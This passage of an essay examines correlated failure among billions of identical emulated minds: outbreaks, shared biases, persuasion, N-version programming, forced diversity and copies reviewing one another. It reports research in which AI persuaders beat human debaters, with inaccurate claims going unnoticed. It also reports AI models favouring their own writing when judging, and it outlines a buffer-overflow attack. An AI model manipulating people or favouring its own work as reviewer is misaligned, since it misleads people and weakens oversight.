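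Operators may also have very little time to investigate. At 1,000 times human speed, a symptom that appears a subjective week before collapse gives them ten minutes' warning. Monitoring would have to be automatic, or done by other ems running at least as fast as the copies. Observers from the same clan would be a poor choice, since they might be falling ill too.

### Pausing, restoring and rearranging the copies

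Pausing the copies stops their suffering and prevents further deterioration, because a paused mind experiences nothing. It also stops their work, and a city could not easily do without all its doctors at once. If the operator pauses only the copies who are ill, the others may have to take on their work, which would make matters worse if overwork caused the breakdown. Pausing does not treat the illness, since each copy resumes in the state it was in when paused.

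The operator could instead restore the copies from an earlier snapshot, but this also restores the flaw. For the man whose disorder appears at 60, a snapshot from age 50 gives the copies another 3.7 days before the disorder appears, and one from age 59 gives them nine hours. If the operator kept restoring the age-50 snapshot, the copies would live through their fifties repeatedly, with no memory of the previous times.

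Restoring a snapshot does more good if the operator changes something before restarting it. If overwork caused the breakdown, lighter work might prevent another. If a treatment exists, the copies could start it before the symptoms appear. Restoring copies who have learned that they will be deleted would only make them forget it. To keep them calm, the operator would have to lie to them or stop deleting them.

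It may also be hard to know which snapshot to restore. An illness can begin long before anyone notices it, so yesterday's snapshot may already be affected. An older snapshot is more likely to be healthy, but restoring it erases more of the copy's life. Someone who could accept losing an evening might regard losing ten years as close to death.

Staggering the copies' ages would slow an outbreak. If the billion copies had ages spread evenly between 50 and 60, the oldest would begin to fall ill at once and most of the youngest about 3.7 days later, with roughly 100 million new cases every nine hours. The operator would have longer to find a treatment, but without one every copy would still fall ill. Running a few copies ahead of the others could give an earlier warning. Staggering would not protect against bad news, which can reach copies of all ages on the same day. It could even be a source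 of bad news, because Hanson expects ems to learn about their own future by watching older copies in the same jobs, and the younger copies would see what was going to happen to them.

The operator could also vary the copies' work and the people they spend time with. This reduces their shared stress and might stop one team's panic from recurring in every identical team. Hanson expects teams in large labour markets to socialise mostly among themselves, so the operator would have to mix them deliberately. But these changes would not prevent a disorder that arises in any job, and researchers do not know which differences in experience protect people. The twins in Ottesen and colleagues' study had faced similar amounts of adversity, yet only one in each pair became ill.

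### What an operator owes to damaged copies

If none of these measures works, the operator may be left with a billion copies who cannot recover. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for deciding how to treat virtual animals. In Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*, he suggests assuming that any emulated system could have the same mental processes as whatever it emulates. He is similarly cautious about human emulations in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, where he says flawed scans could produce brain-damaged emulations whom "we have a duty to take care of". He says it might be wrong to switch them off, and he was unsure whether researchers could store them while trying to make a better version.

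Sandberg was discussing faulty scans, but the same duty seems to apply to a sound copy that later breaks down. *Can software suffer?*, a summary of his paper, also raises the question of what happens if someone ends one version of an emulation and leaves others running. If only one copy became ill, an operator could argue that the person lives on in good health elsewhere. But if the whole clan broke down, the only healthy versions left might be in storage, and they might have the same flaw.

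Sandberg has suggested giving virtual painkillers to emulated mice. An operator might be able to relieve a copy's distress in a similar way, even without a cure. The relief could hide the symptoms that monitoring depends on, so the operator would have to record them some other way.

If copies can suffer, the harm grows with their number. A billion copies in distress for one subjective day would experience a total of 2.7 million years of suffering. Some people might count exactly identical experiences only once, but copies who had lived apart would have different experiences. *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) argues that the vulnerability of conscious emulations is more a matter of institutional design than of individual ethics, and the speed of a breakdown supports that view. At 1,000 times human speed, the subjective day would last 86 seconds. No human supervisor could deliberate that quickly,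 so the operator would have to decide in advance what should trigger a pause and who would care for the copies afterwards.

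## Whether humanity is already a cognitive monoculture

Replacing a billion different people with a billion copies adds a danger only if the people don't already share the same weaknesses. People do share basic biological weaknesses. General anaesthetics work on practically everyone, and anyone who goes without sleep for long enough stops thinking clearly. But an attacker has to bring the anaesthetic to each victim, which limits the damage. A misleading argument can reach millions of people in one broadcast, so how alike people are in their judgement matters more.

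### Biases that recur across countries

One way to test whether humanity is already a cognitive monoculture is to repeat the same psychological experiment in many countries. *Many labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) did this for 28 published findings. It recruited 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories, and ran each experiment on about half of these people. The median number of participants per finding was 7,021, compared with 112 in the original studies (Medical Xpress, 2018).

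Fifteen of the 28 findings held up by the usual statistical standard, and 14 by a much stricter one. Correspondence bias, the tendency to explain what people do by their character and overlook their situation, was among the reliable ones. Findings generally either held up everywhere or failed everywhere. Eleven of the 28 varied between samples by more than chance would explain, but only one varied even moderately.

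Most of the effects were weak, though. Psychologists often measure the size of an effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The median *d* was 0.60 in the original studies and 0.15 in the replications. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.15 means that a random member of the affected group outscores a random member of the other group 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The median includes the findings that failed to replicate, so those that held up were generally stronger. Still, a bias that appears in every country can be a poor predictor of what one person will do.

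Some stronger effects recur too. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people depart from strict calculation when they choose between risks. They tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble with a slightly higher average payout, yet will gamble to avoid a sure loss. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put 17 of the original 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the currencies. They reproduced the results for 94% of the questions overall and for 69% to 94% in individual countries, though most effects were smaller than in 1979. A swindler who presents an investment as a way to recover a loss could therefore expect similar wording to tempt many people in both Chile and Norway.

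### The dispute over unrepresentative samples

Agreement between countries means less if researchers test the same sort of person in each. In 2010, Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that psychologists relied far too heavily on people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies. All three later joined Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues in applying this criticism to Many Labs 2. Their 2024 paper, *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, points out that 39% of the study's participants were in the United States. All the participants were recruited through universities or Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, while more than 700 million adults worldwide have never been to school. Simulations also suggested that the study had little power to detect cultural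 differences.

Yet when Schimmelpfennig and colleagues reanalysed the data with other measures of culture, the conclusions hardly changed. These critics would have been glad to find cultural differences, so educated people who use computers do seem to share these biases to about the same degree wherever they live. They are roughly the right group to compare with a clan of office workers, but the results are much weaker evidence about subsistence farmers.

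The best-known evidence that people differ more deeply comes from the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line ending in fins that spread outwards looks longer than an equal line ending in arrowheads. In the 1960s, Marshall Segall and others tested nearly 2,000 people in 16 societies. Students in Evanston, Illinois, showed a strong illusion, while the San, hunter-gatherers in southern Africa, seemed hardly to see it. Segall proposed that people who grow up among carpentered walls and corners learn to read such angles as signs of depth. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan made this one of their leading examples of psychological differences between societies.

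*Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) argues that this explanation is almost certainly false. In one study it cites, surgeons in India gave sight to nine children who had been blind from birth with cataracts, and all nine showed the illusion within hours of first seeing clearly. Henrich and others objected that the sample was tiny and the measure crude. But if the children had been guessing, the chance of all nine giving the illusory answer would have been less than 1 in 500. People blind from birth also experience the illusion by touch when they run a finger along raised lines.

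Amir and Firestone also find serious problems in Segall's fieldwork. Segall's team worked through interpreters and excluded many participants, including some who gave the illusory answer every time. If the team had kept everyone, the Zulu sample would have been closer to the Western ones. People in all but two of the non-Western samples lived mainly in rectangular houses, so carpentry could hardly explain the differences between those samples.

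These objections seriously weaken the carpentry explanation, but they don't rule out cultural differences in perception. The Coffer illusion is a pattern in which a viewer can see either rectangles or circles. According to *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, 97% of American and British participants saw only rectangles or saw them first, whereas 96% of Himba participants from traditional villages in Namibia saw only circles or saw them first. *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception* extends the comparison to several more illusions, some of which researchers had assumed were universal.

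If the Coffer figures are right, communities differ in how they see this illusion, but people within each community nearly all see it the same way. A trick that depended on seeing rectangles first would work on almost everyone in London and almost nobody in those villages. But an illusion need not lead to a mistake. A carpenter who has measured the two Müller-Lyer lines still sees one as longer, but will cut the wood to the right length. Measuring prevents this mistake even when every carpenter sees the same illusion, and it would work equally well for copies.

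### A shared bias and a shared failure

Replication studies measure averages, and people can share a bias on average without making the same mistake at the same time. Ruggeri and colleagues mention an earlier test of prospect theory in which most people fitted the general pattern, but no individual showed all nine of the supposedly irrational behaviours.

Suppose a forged letter asks an office to pay a large bill, and a common bias gives each reader a 60% chance of believing it. Among a large number of different people, about 40% will doubt the letter, and any of them may object. Now suppose the readers are copies started that morning from one snapshot, and they respond identically. Over many different letters, the copies might also believe 60%, so a survey would find the same bias in both populations. But each letter fools either every copy or none, and when it fools them all, nobody objects.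 An attacker who had tested letters on a stolen snapshot would send only the ones that work, raising the success rate from 60% to nearly 100%.

How much the doubters help also depends on the office's rules. Suppose ten readers judge each letter, without rehearsal by the attacker, and that different people judge independently:

| Rule for paying | Chance that ten different people pay | Chance that ten copies pay |
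|---|---|---|
| One reader decides | 60% | 60% |
| At least six of the ten must agree | 63% | 60% |
| All ten must agree | 0.6% | 60% |

With a majority vote, the human office does slightly worse than a single reader, because most people have the bias and their votes decide the outcome. Requiring unanimity cuts the office's risk about a hundredfold, but no voting rule helps the copies.

The data on groups of three human forecasters showed that people's errors are correlated, so the true risk under unanimity would be higher than 0.6%. Requiring unanimity also delays genuine bills. The office will hold up about 40% of them if each reader independently doubts 5%.

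### What ended past collective failures

Large numbers of people have failed together despite their differences. In 1720, shares in Britain's South Sea Company rose roughly eightfold in about six months, then lost most of their value by the end of the year. Even Isaac Newton, who had sold at a profit, bought back in at a higher price and lost heavily. Archibald Hutcheson, a member of Parliament, published calculations suggesting the shares were worth far less than their price, but people kept buying until money and credit ran short.

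Differences of opinion limited the population's total losses. Everyone who bought at the peak bought from somebody willing to sell, so a lot of the money just changed hands. If all the traders were copies who wanted to buy at the same moment, they would find no sellers among themselves.

A single type of fraud can draw in most of a country. In the mid-1990s, about two-thirds of Albania's population put money into pyramid schemes, which pay earlier investors with later investors' money. The schemes collapsed in early 1997, and around 2,000 people died in the unrest that followed. Albanians had lived under communism until a few years earlier, and their shared inexperience with financial markets left very different people open to the same fraud. The damage stayed mostly within Albania because the schemes took their money mainly from Albanians. Foreign advisers, including the International Monetary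 Fund, had warned about the schemes, but the government acted late.

Dissent is of little use if nobody with authority acts on it. This is partly why Bernard Madoff's fraud in the United States lasted for decades. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, repeatedly warned the securities regulator from 2000 onwards, but the fraud ended only in December 2008, when clients caught in the financial crisis asked for more money than Madoff had.

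In mass psychogenic illness, symptoms spread through a group with no infection or poison to explain them. In 1962, fits of laughing and crying affected 95 of the 159 pupils at a girls' boarding school in Tanganyika, now part of Tanzania. The teachers were unaffected, but they differed from the girls in age and position as well as personality, so their immunity may have come from circumstances, which could also differ between identical copies. When the school closed, pupils went home and similar outbreaks began in nearby villages. Separating the girls seems to have helped the illness spread, because it brought them into contact with new groups. The outbreaks faded over the following months, and it isn't clear why.

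All these failures took weeks or longer to develop, which gave people elsewhere time to hear about them. They are also a biased sample. Historians seldom record a swindle that fails because its first few targets see through it, so famous disasters probably understate how often human variety prevents such failures.

### One persuader and many different minds

Experiments can test more directly whether one persuader can move many different people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or AI persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind they had. A control group chatted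 with an AI about a non-political topic.

The AI persuaders were leading models from several companies, with instructions to persuade by providing information. The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition:

| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
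|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI.

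Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants into 49 overlapping groups by characteristics such as demographics and politics, and the AI was clearly more persuasive than the humans in 45 of them, so its advantage did not depend on one susceptible type of person. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes separate experiments in which AI persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. It also reports conflicting evidence on whether tailoring a message to each listener helps much. If tailoring adds little, an attacker can persuade many people in a varied population without studying them individually.

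Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead mainly to the amount of information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When they limited it to messages as short and slow as a debater's, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether the listener thought the persuader had lied. This makes it less likely that people who resist a manipulation will warn others, since they can remain unconvinced without realising that anything is wrong.

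Even so, the AI failed to persuade just over half of the participants who began by opposing a proposal. The other 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human. The AI's effect also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later.

In the fourth experiment, the persuaders asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by about 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

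The participants were online volunteers who risked at most £1. A manipulator might do worse when asking for someone's savings, or better over repeated conversations, which Hackenburg and colleagues leave for future research. The experiments therefore don't set an upper limit on persuasion, but they show that a persuader can outperform every human it competes with and still fail with about half of its opponents.

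### Variety and institutions together

Human variety protects better against everyone failing at once than against most people failing. When two-thirds of a country joined the pyramid schemes, the remaining third still had their savings and could warn others and help to rebuild. A population of identical copies would have no such group.

Much of the remaining protection comes from institutions, many of which copies could also have. One is a waiting period before any decision that is hard to reverse, which gives the effect of a persuasive conversation time to fade. A ten-month wait would be impractical for most human decisions. If persuasion fades at the same subjective rate in copies, a clan running at 1,000 times human speed would need to wait only about seven hours. The wait would do little good if the manipulator could keep talking to the copies throughout.

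Other institutions work because the people in them differ. A unanimity rule needs somebody who disagrees, and an audit needs an auditor who doubts what the cashier believed. A clan would therefore need auditors from a different template, or a safeguard that doesn't rely on anyone's judgement, such as a fixed limit on payment size.

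## Diversifying copied minds on purpose

An auditor from another template protects a clan only if the auditor and the clan make different mistakes. An operator can make copies differ in at least six ways, listed here from the shallowest change to the deepest:

| What differs | Shared weakness it can remove | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and context | Failures that one routine, prompt or document sets off | Everything in the template and the emulator |
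| Internal representation, at random and in secret | Attacks that rely on knowing where the software stores things | Any attack through what the mind sees, hears or reads |
| Education after one snapshot | Gaps in knowledge and habits that form after the snapshot | Temperament, latent illness and earlier beliefs |
| Modified templates | The trait that the operator changed | Every other trait, and any side effect of the change |
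| Original people or models | Personal biases, memories and disorders | Weaknesses common to people, or to models with similar training |
| Running software | Bugs and faulty updates in one emulator | The mind's psychology, and mistakes that separate programmers all make |

### Different instructions and education

Instructions are the easiest to vary, because the operator doesn't have to change the mind itself. One office could check invoices by telephoning the supplier and another by comparing them with past invoices, so a forgery that passes in one office might fail in the other. This helps only while the copies follow the routine, so a manipulator can defeat it by persuading a copy to make an exception.

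Educating the copies differently has a deeper effect, since it changes what they know. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study a simpler version of the problem, in which several firms each train a program to sort cases into two classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who won't. Cohen and colleagues ask how often every firm's program will be wrong about the same applicant, and distinguish two causes.

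One cause is missing data. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is of an unusual kind, and all the firms train on the same 1,000 random cases. There is about a 37% chance that those cases include nobody of that kind. Every program then lacks data on such applicants, and retraining on the same cases with different random choices won't help. Cutting that chance to 0.1% takes about seven times as much data. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can avoid an increase of this sort.

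The other cause is the random choices made during training. With typical data, many of those choices may lead to the right answer. Suppose a program gets a certain applicant wrong 5% of the time, and retraining it on a fresh sample of data with the same random choices changes its answer at most 1% of the time. Then, by the theorem, for at least 90% of data samples, five programs trained separately on the same sample will all be wrong about that applicant less than once in 3,000 times.

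Programs this stable need a lot of data, so it is usually better to give each program its own share. If the shares are independent and each program is wrong about an applicant with probability *q*, all *k* programs are wrong with probability *qᵏ*. A more direct approach would be to penalise programs during training for making the same errors. Cohen and colleagues leave that to future work, so their paper is not evidence that it works.

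These theorems are discouraging for copies of an educated adult. Every copy shares the decades of experience in the snapshot, and separate courses afterwards make only the later lessons independent. If the original person learned at six to trust anyone in uniform, a law degree may not change that. An operator who wants education to make the copies substantially different should probably start from a snapshot of someone young and accept that training will take longer.

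### Secret differences in the machinery

Software randomisation varies a program's internal details from one computer to another without changing what the user sees. Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) proposed it in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*. They had noticed that programming languages leave many details open, such as where a program keeps a variable in memory, yet these details are the same on nearly all computers. Attackers depend on this uniformity. By 1989, observers of the Morris worm had pointed out that it could infect only a few types of machine, but Forrest and colleagues knew of no security system that used diversity as a defence.

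They tried it against a common attack called a buffer overflow, which works like this:

1. A program sets aside a block of memory for some text, but doesn't check that the text will fit.
2. Near that block, the program keeps a return address, which tells the processor where to find its next instructions once the current routine ends.
3. The attacker sends text that is too long. The excess overwrites the return address, and the processor goes to the attacker's instructions instead.
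4. To hit the return address, the attacker must know how far it is from the start of the block. On identical computers, this distance is always the same.

Forrest and colleagues altered a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, so that it added a random 8 to 64 bytes to every block larger than 16 bytes. A known attack on a Linux printing program then failed, and the two programs they timed ran at almost the same speed. But the padding came in only eight sizes, so an attacker who guessed the size of one block could still be right on about one computer in eight. A defender protecting a billion computers would want far more possibilities.

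Barrantes, Ackley and colleagues (2003), in *Randomized instruction set emulation to disrupt binary code injection attacks*, went further and gave a program its own private instruction set, so that any instructions an attacker injected would be gibberish. As *N-Variant Systems* points out, all these methods work only as long as the random choices stay secret.

Something similar is possible for a mind. In a trained neural network, an operator can renumber the units in a layer and move their connections to match without changing what the network computes. An emulator could likewise store each copy's simulated neurons in a new random order whenever the copy starts. If an attacker learned from a stolen snapshot which stored numbers to overwrite to make the woman obedient, the same edit would damage unrelated neurons in every other copy. A patient attacker who could read a copy's whole file might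 still work out the new order from the pattern of connections, so randomizing the order would be better at stopping mass attacks than at protecting any one copy.

Automated diversity would do little to protect copied minds against persuasion, because it leaves their behaviour unchanged. To resist a manipulator who can persuade the other copies, a copy has to respond differently from them.

### Programs by separate authors

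Software engineers have long tried to get different responses by having people work separately. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, all the versions run on each input, and the majority's answer is used. The usual argument for the method rests on the assumption that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

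Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of the tests eight versions failed.

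Using programmers from two universities didn't prevent shared faults, since every common fault that Knight and Leveson analysed involved versions from both. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when precision is limited. Others handled only one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the programmers' mathematics and found nothing wrong with the specification. Experience didn't prevent shared mistakes either, since the programmer with the most real-time experience made several that others also made.

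Knight and Leveson drew cautious conclusions from their test of one fairly short program. They said that N-version programming might still be worthwhile, though less reliable than if the versions failed independently. Supporters of the method nevertheless criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed it.

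Forty years later, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software. They gave the original specification to five agents running 23 models between them and asked for a program in each of three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those 48 never failed in the million tests that followed. But joint failures were nearly four times as common as they would have been if the programs had failed independently. In 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs they could compare from different agents, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

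Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometry error. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

Voting still helped. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus tried every possible trio of the 48 programs, and a trio failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 times for a single program. All of these failures came from a minority of the trios. About 68% of trios never failed, which is not much better than the 56% of single programs that never failed. The other trios failed about 416 times each on average, and none failed more than 419 times. Presumably, most of them contained at least two programs with the same geometrical error, so the vote went to the wrong answer. Voting helped mainly by overruling the occasional program that had thousands of failures of its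 own.

Campos (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covers many more tasks, with twelve models solving 224 problems in five languages. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When one model wrote all the programs in a group, they achieved less than 30%. Of these measurements, this is the closest to a clan voting on its own work, and it still shows some benefit.

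### Why separate work fails together

A year before the Knight–Leveson paper, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that people who never communicate can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for everyone.

Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input *x*. This is the difficulty of the input. Two versions chosen separately will both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all the inputs gives

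P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average over inputs and Var the variance. The second step is just the definition of variance. The term (E[θ])² is what independence predicts, and the variance of difficulty comes on top of it. Since a variance is never negative, separately made versions can't be expected to do better than independence. They match it only if every input is equally hard.

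For example, suppose separately developed versions fail half the time on 1% of inputs and 0.5% of the time on the rest. The average difficulty is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005, or about 1%. If their failures were independent, two versions would both fail about once in 10,000 inputs. The actual rate is 0.01 × 0.25 + 0.99 × 0.000025, or about once in 400, which is about 25 times as high.

The formula also applies to minds, with people in place of programs and situations in place of inputs. Two strangers will both fall for the most convincing frauds. Identical copies on a deterministic emulator are the extreme case because their θ is always 1 or 0. If one copy fails with probability *p*, the formula gives *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*), which equals *p*.

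### Forcing minds to differ

Eckhardt and Lee's model describes teams that have a free hand, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains. A manager can instead require each team to use a different method. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to this case, which they called forced diversity. Each method now has its own difficulty, θ_A or θ_B, and

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

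Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the example above, suppose each method has its own 1% of hard inputs:

| Two versions | Chance that both fail |
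|---|---|
| Same method | About 1 in 400 |
| Different methods, with half of the hard inputs in common | About 1 in 770 |
| Independent failures | About 1 in 10,100 |
| Different methods, with no hard inputs in common | About 1 in 13,400 |

Joint failure is 34 times less frequent in the last row than in the first, although no version has become more reliable. But most of that gain depends on the methods having different hard inputs. If they share half of their hard inputs, joint failure is only about half as frequent as with one method, and still 13 times as frequent as it would be if failures were independent.

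Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, reaches the same conclusion from a model of hardware, but claims only that diverse versions could in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller show that diverse decisions during development make diverse behaviour likely but do not guarantee it. For certain systems that need just one working version, they found the best way to divide development methods among the versions. For systems in which two out of three versions must agree, they found no simple rule whose conditions anyone could check in practice.

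For copied minds, forced diversity means choosing templates because their weaknesses differ. An operator might pair a trusting clerk with a suspicious one. The trusting clerk would pay some forged bills and the suspicious clerk would refuse some real ones, but they would rarely misjudge the same bill. If the operator picked the two best clerks without looking at how they failed, they might well be the same sort of person. Hanson's competitive economy would also pick templates without looking at how they failed, so a thousand clans that win the same contest could be much more alike than a thousand people chosen at random.

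An operator could also diversify the copies by modifying the template, making some copies a little less trusting and leaving the rest alone. That might be enough to protect against confidence tricks, but the modified copies would keep the original's memories and any latent illness.

### Different makers and the same news

AI models offer some evidence on how much it helps to copy different originals. Begin and colleagues found a lower ρ across runs of different models than across runs of one model, so changing models reduced shared failure. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, a September 2026 study of simulated financial markets, examined whether it also matters if the models come from different companies.

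Seven models each decided how to trade in 64 situations. The researchers removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then measured how strongly the rest was correlated for each of the 21 pairs of models. The correlation rose with the pair's general ability. Coming from the same company made no detectable difference. As a result, capable models from different companies were more correlated than weak models from the same company.

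That is a reason not to measure diversity by counting suppliers, but the evidence is thin. The study lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so a comparison of seven of them contains only three same-company pairs. That is too few to show that the company doesn't matter, and SynthAVE, with 21 AI judges, found higher correlations within families of models than between them. The researchers also measured similar behaviour whether or not it was mistaken, so a shared sensible response to a market trend would count as much as a foolish one.

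Using models from different makers might not help much, because the makers train them on overlapping text. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine AI models. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same coding errors. Emulated people would not share a training set in this way, though people from the same school or profession might come close.

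The market study also tested the effect of shared information. The researchers ran markets with one kind of model at a time, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. As models replaced the random traders, the price followed the true value more closely. The researchers then showed every model the same commentary, claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. When models made all the trades, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as it did with random traders alone. The commentary misled all three models tested, including models from different companies.

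The study explains this by attributing each trader's errors to its model family, information that all traders share, and chance events that affect only that trader. If these account for 40%, 30% and 30% of the variance, the errors of two traders from the same family have a correlation of 0.7, and those of two traders from different families have a correlation of 0.3. Adding more model families can't lower the correlation below 0.3 while all traders read the same news. Giving traders different instructions and sources of information removes this shared weakness, even though such changes may look superficial.

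### Different running software

The Knight–Leveson result applies most directly to the emulator, which is an ordinary program. An operator who ran half the copies on one emulator and half on another, written by different programmers, would expect most software failures to affect only half the copies. Some failures could still affect them all, because separate programmers make some of the same mistakes.

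An operator could also run one mind on two emulators and pause it whenever their outputs differed. Knight and Leveson describe a similar check on the Airbus A310, which controlled its slats and flaps with two programs on different processors and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Pausing is safer than voting when nobody knows which emulator is right, but the check misses any error that both emulators make in the same way.

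Rounding would complicate comparisons between runs. In an earlier experiment with the missile problem, correct programs seemed to disagree because they did their sums in different orders and so rounded differently. The problem could be much worse with emulated brains, because a tiny difference might grow until the brains in the two runs were thinking about different things. The operator would have to restart both runs from the same state at short intervals and compare only what happened between restarts.

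### Copies as reviewers of one another

Most organisations ask one person to check another's work, and a clan could easily supply a reviewer for every worker. Ghanem applies Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning to this arrangement. Let *b*(*x*) be the probability that a worker makes a mistake on job *x*, and *t*(*x*) the probability that the reviewer misses it. The share of jobs that go out with an undetected mistake is

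E[*b t*] = E[*b*] E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

Copies tend to make the covariance large. Suppose 2% of jobs fall in a blind spot of the template. On those jobs, a copy makes a mistake half the time, and a copy reviewing the work misses it 90% of the time. On all other jobs, a copy makes a mistake 1% of the time, and the reviewer misses it 10% of the time. About 1% of all jobs will then go out wrong, which means reviewers miss about half of the workers' mistakes. Multiplying the average mistake rate by the average miss rate would give only 0.23%.

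An ordinary test of the reviewer would not reveal the problem. If the operator planted mistakes in randomly chosen jobs, the reviewer would miss only about 12% of them. Ghanem proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the worker's own mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes that someone planted independently. A ratio of 1 means independence, and here the ratio is about 4.3.

Copies may also judge one another's work too favourably. Ghanem cites work by Panickssery and colleagues in which AI models recognised their own writing and rated it more highly. A person might similarly find a copy's reasoning persuasive because they would have put it the same way. Asking the reviewer to form a view before seeing the worker's answer should reduce this effect, but it can't remove a shared blind spot.

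Copies can still catch each other's slips. If a tired copy misreads a number, a rested one will probably notice, because the slip came mostly from tiredness rather than from the template. An operator could use copies to find slips and keep scarcer reviewers for errors of judgement. Those reviewers need not be minds. A program that adds up invoices, or a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, has none of the template's habits, but such checks only cover errors that somebody has thought to define.

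Nobody has yet measured how AIs from a common source fail when they build, defend and test the same system. Ghanem hypothesizes that the AIs in all three roles will fail together, and results for pairs of programs and for models judging models give this some support.

### Changing a person for other people's safety

Some of these methods face a serious moral objection. They change a copy's character mostly for the benefit of others, even though she may have had nothing wrong with her, whereas repairing a weakness benefits the copy who had it. If an operator needs a copy's consent to repair her mind, the need for consent is even clearer when the operator alters her mind to make the population less uniform.

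The objection is weak against the shallow methods. Storing a copy's neurons in a different order changes nothing she could notice. Sending her to law school while her sister copies study medicine calls for the same sort of consent as any career. The objection is strongest against modified templates, where the operator decides that some copies will be more suspicious, or less attached to their families, than the person they came from.

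Vaccination is an imperfect analogy for the change. People accept vaccines partly to protect others, but vaccines don't alter a person's character, and many people would refuse one that did.

An operator can't justify starting a copy out altered just by saying that she never existed in any other form and so was not changed against her will. The same argument would excuse starting a million copies with severe depression because depressed people happened to be harder to swindle. The original person's agreement before the copying would be a better justification, especially if she could see how a few altered copies had fared, but she would still be agreeing to a life that someone else would have to live.

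A random change protects the copies best if attackers don't know what it is, but this secrecy makes informed consent even harder, because a copy can't be fully informed about a change that nobody will describe to her. She could agree to a range, such as becoming somewhat less trusting by an undisclosed amount, with the right to have the change reversed after a year. Reversal might not be simple, since by then she would have a year of memories as the altered person.

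Using different originals avoids most of this difficulty, because each is already the person the operator wants. They must still agree to be copied, and extra originals cost money to find and train. But an operator who has them doesn't need to alter a copy who refuses, because a copy of someone else can check her work.

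## Exposing copies in stages and separating them with firebreaks

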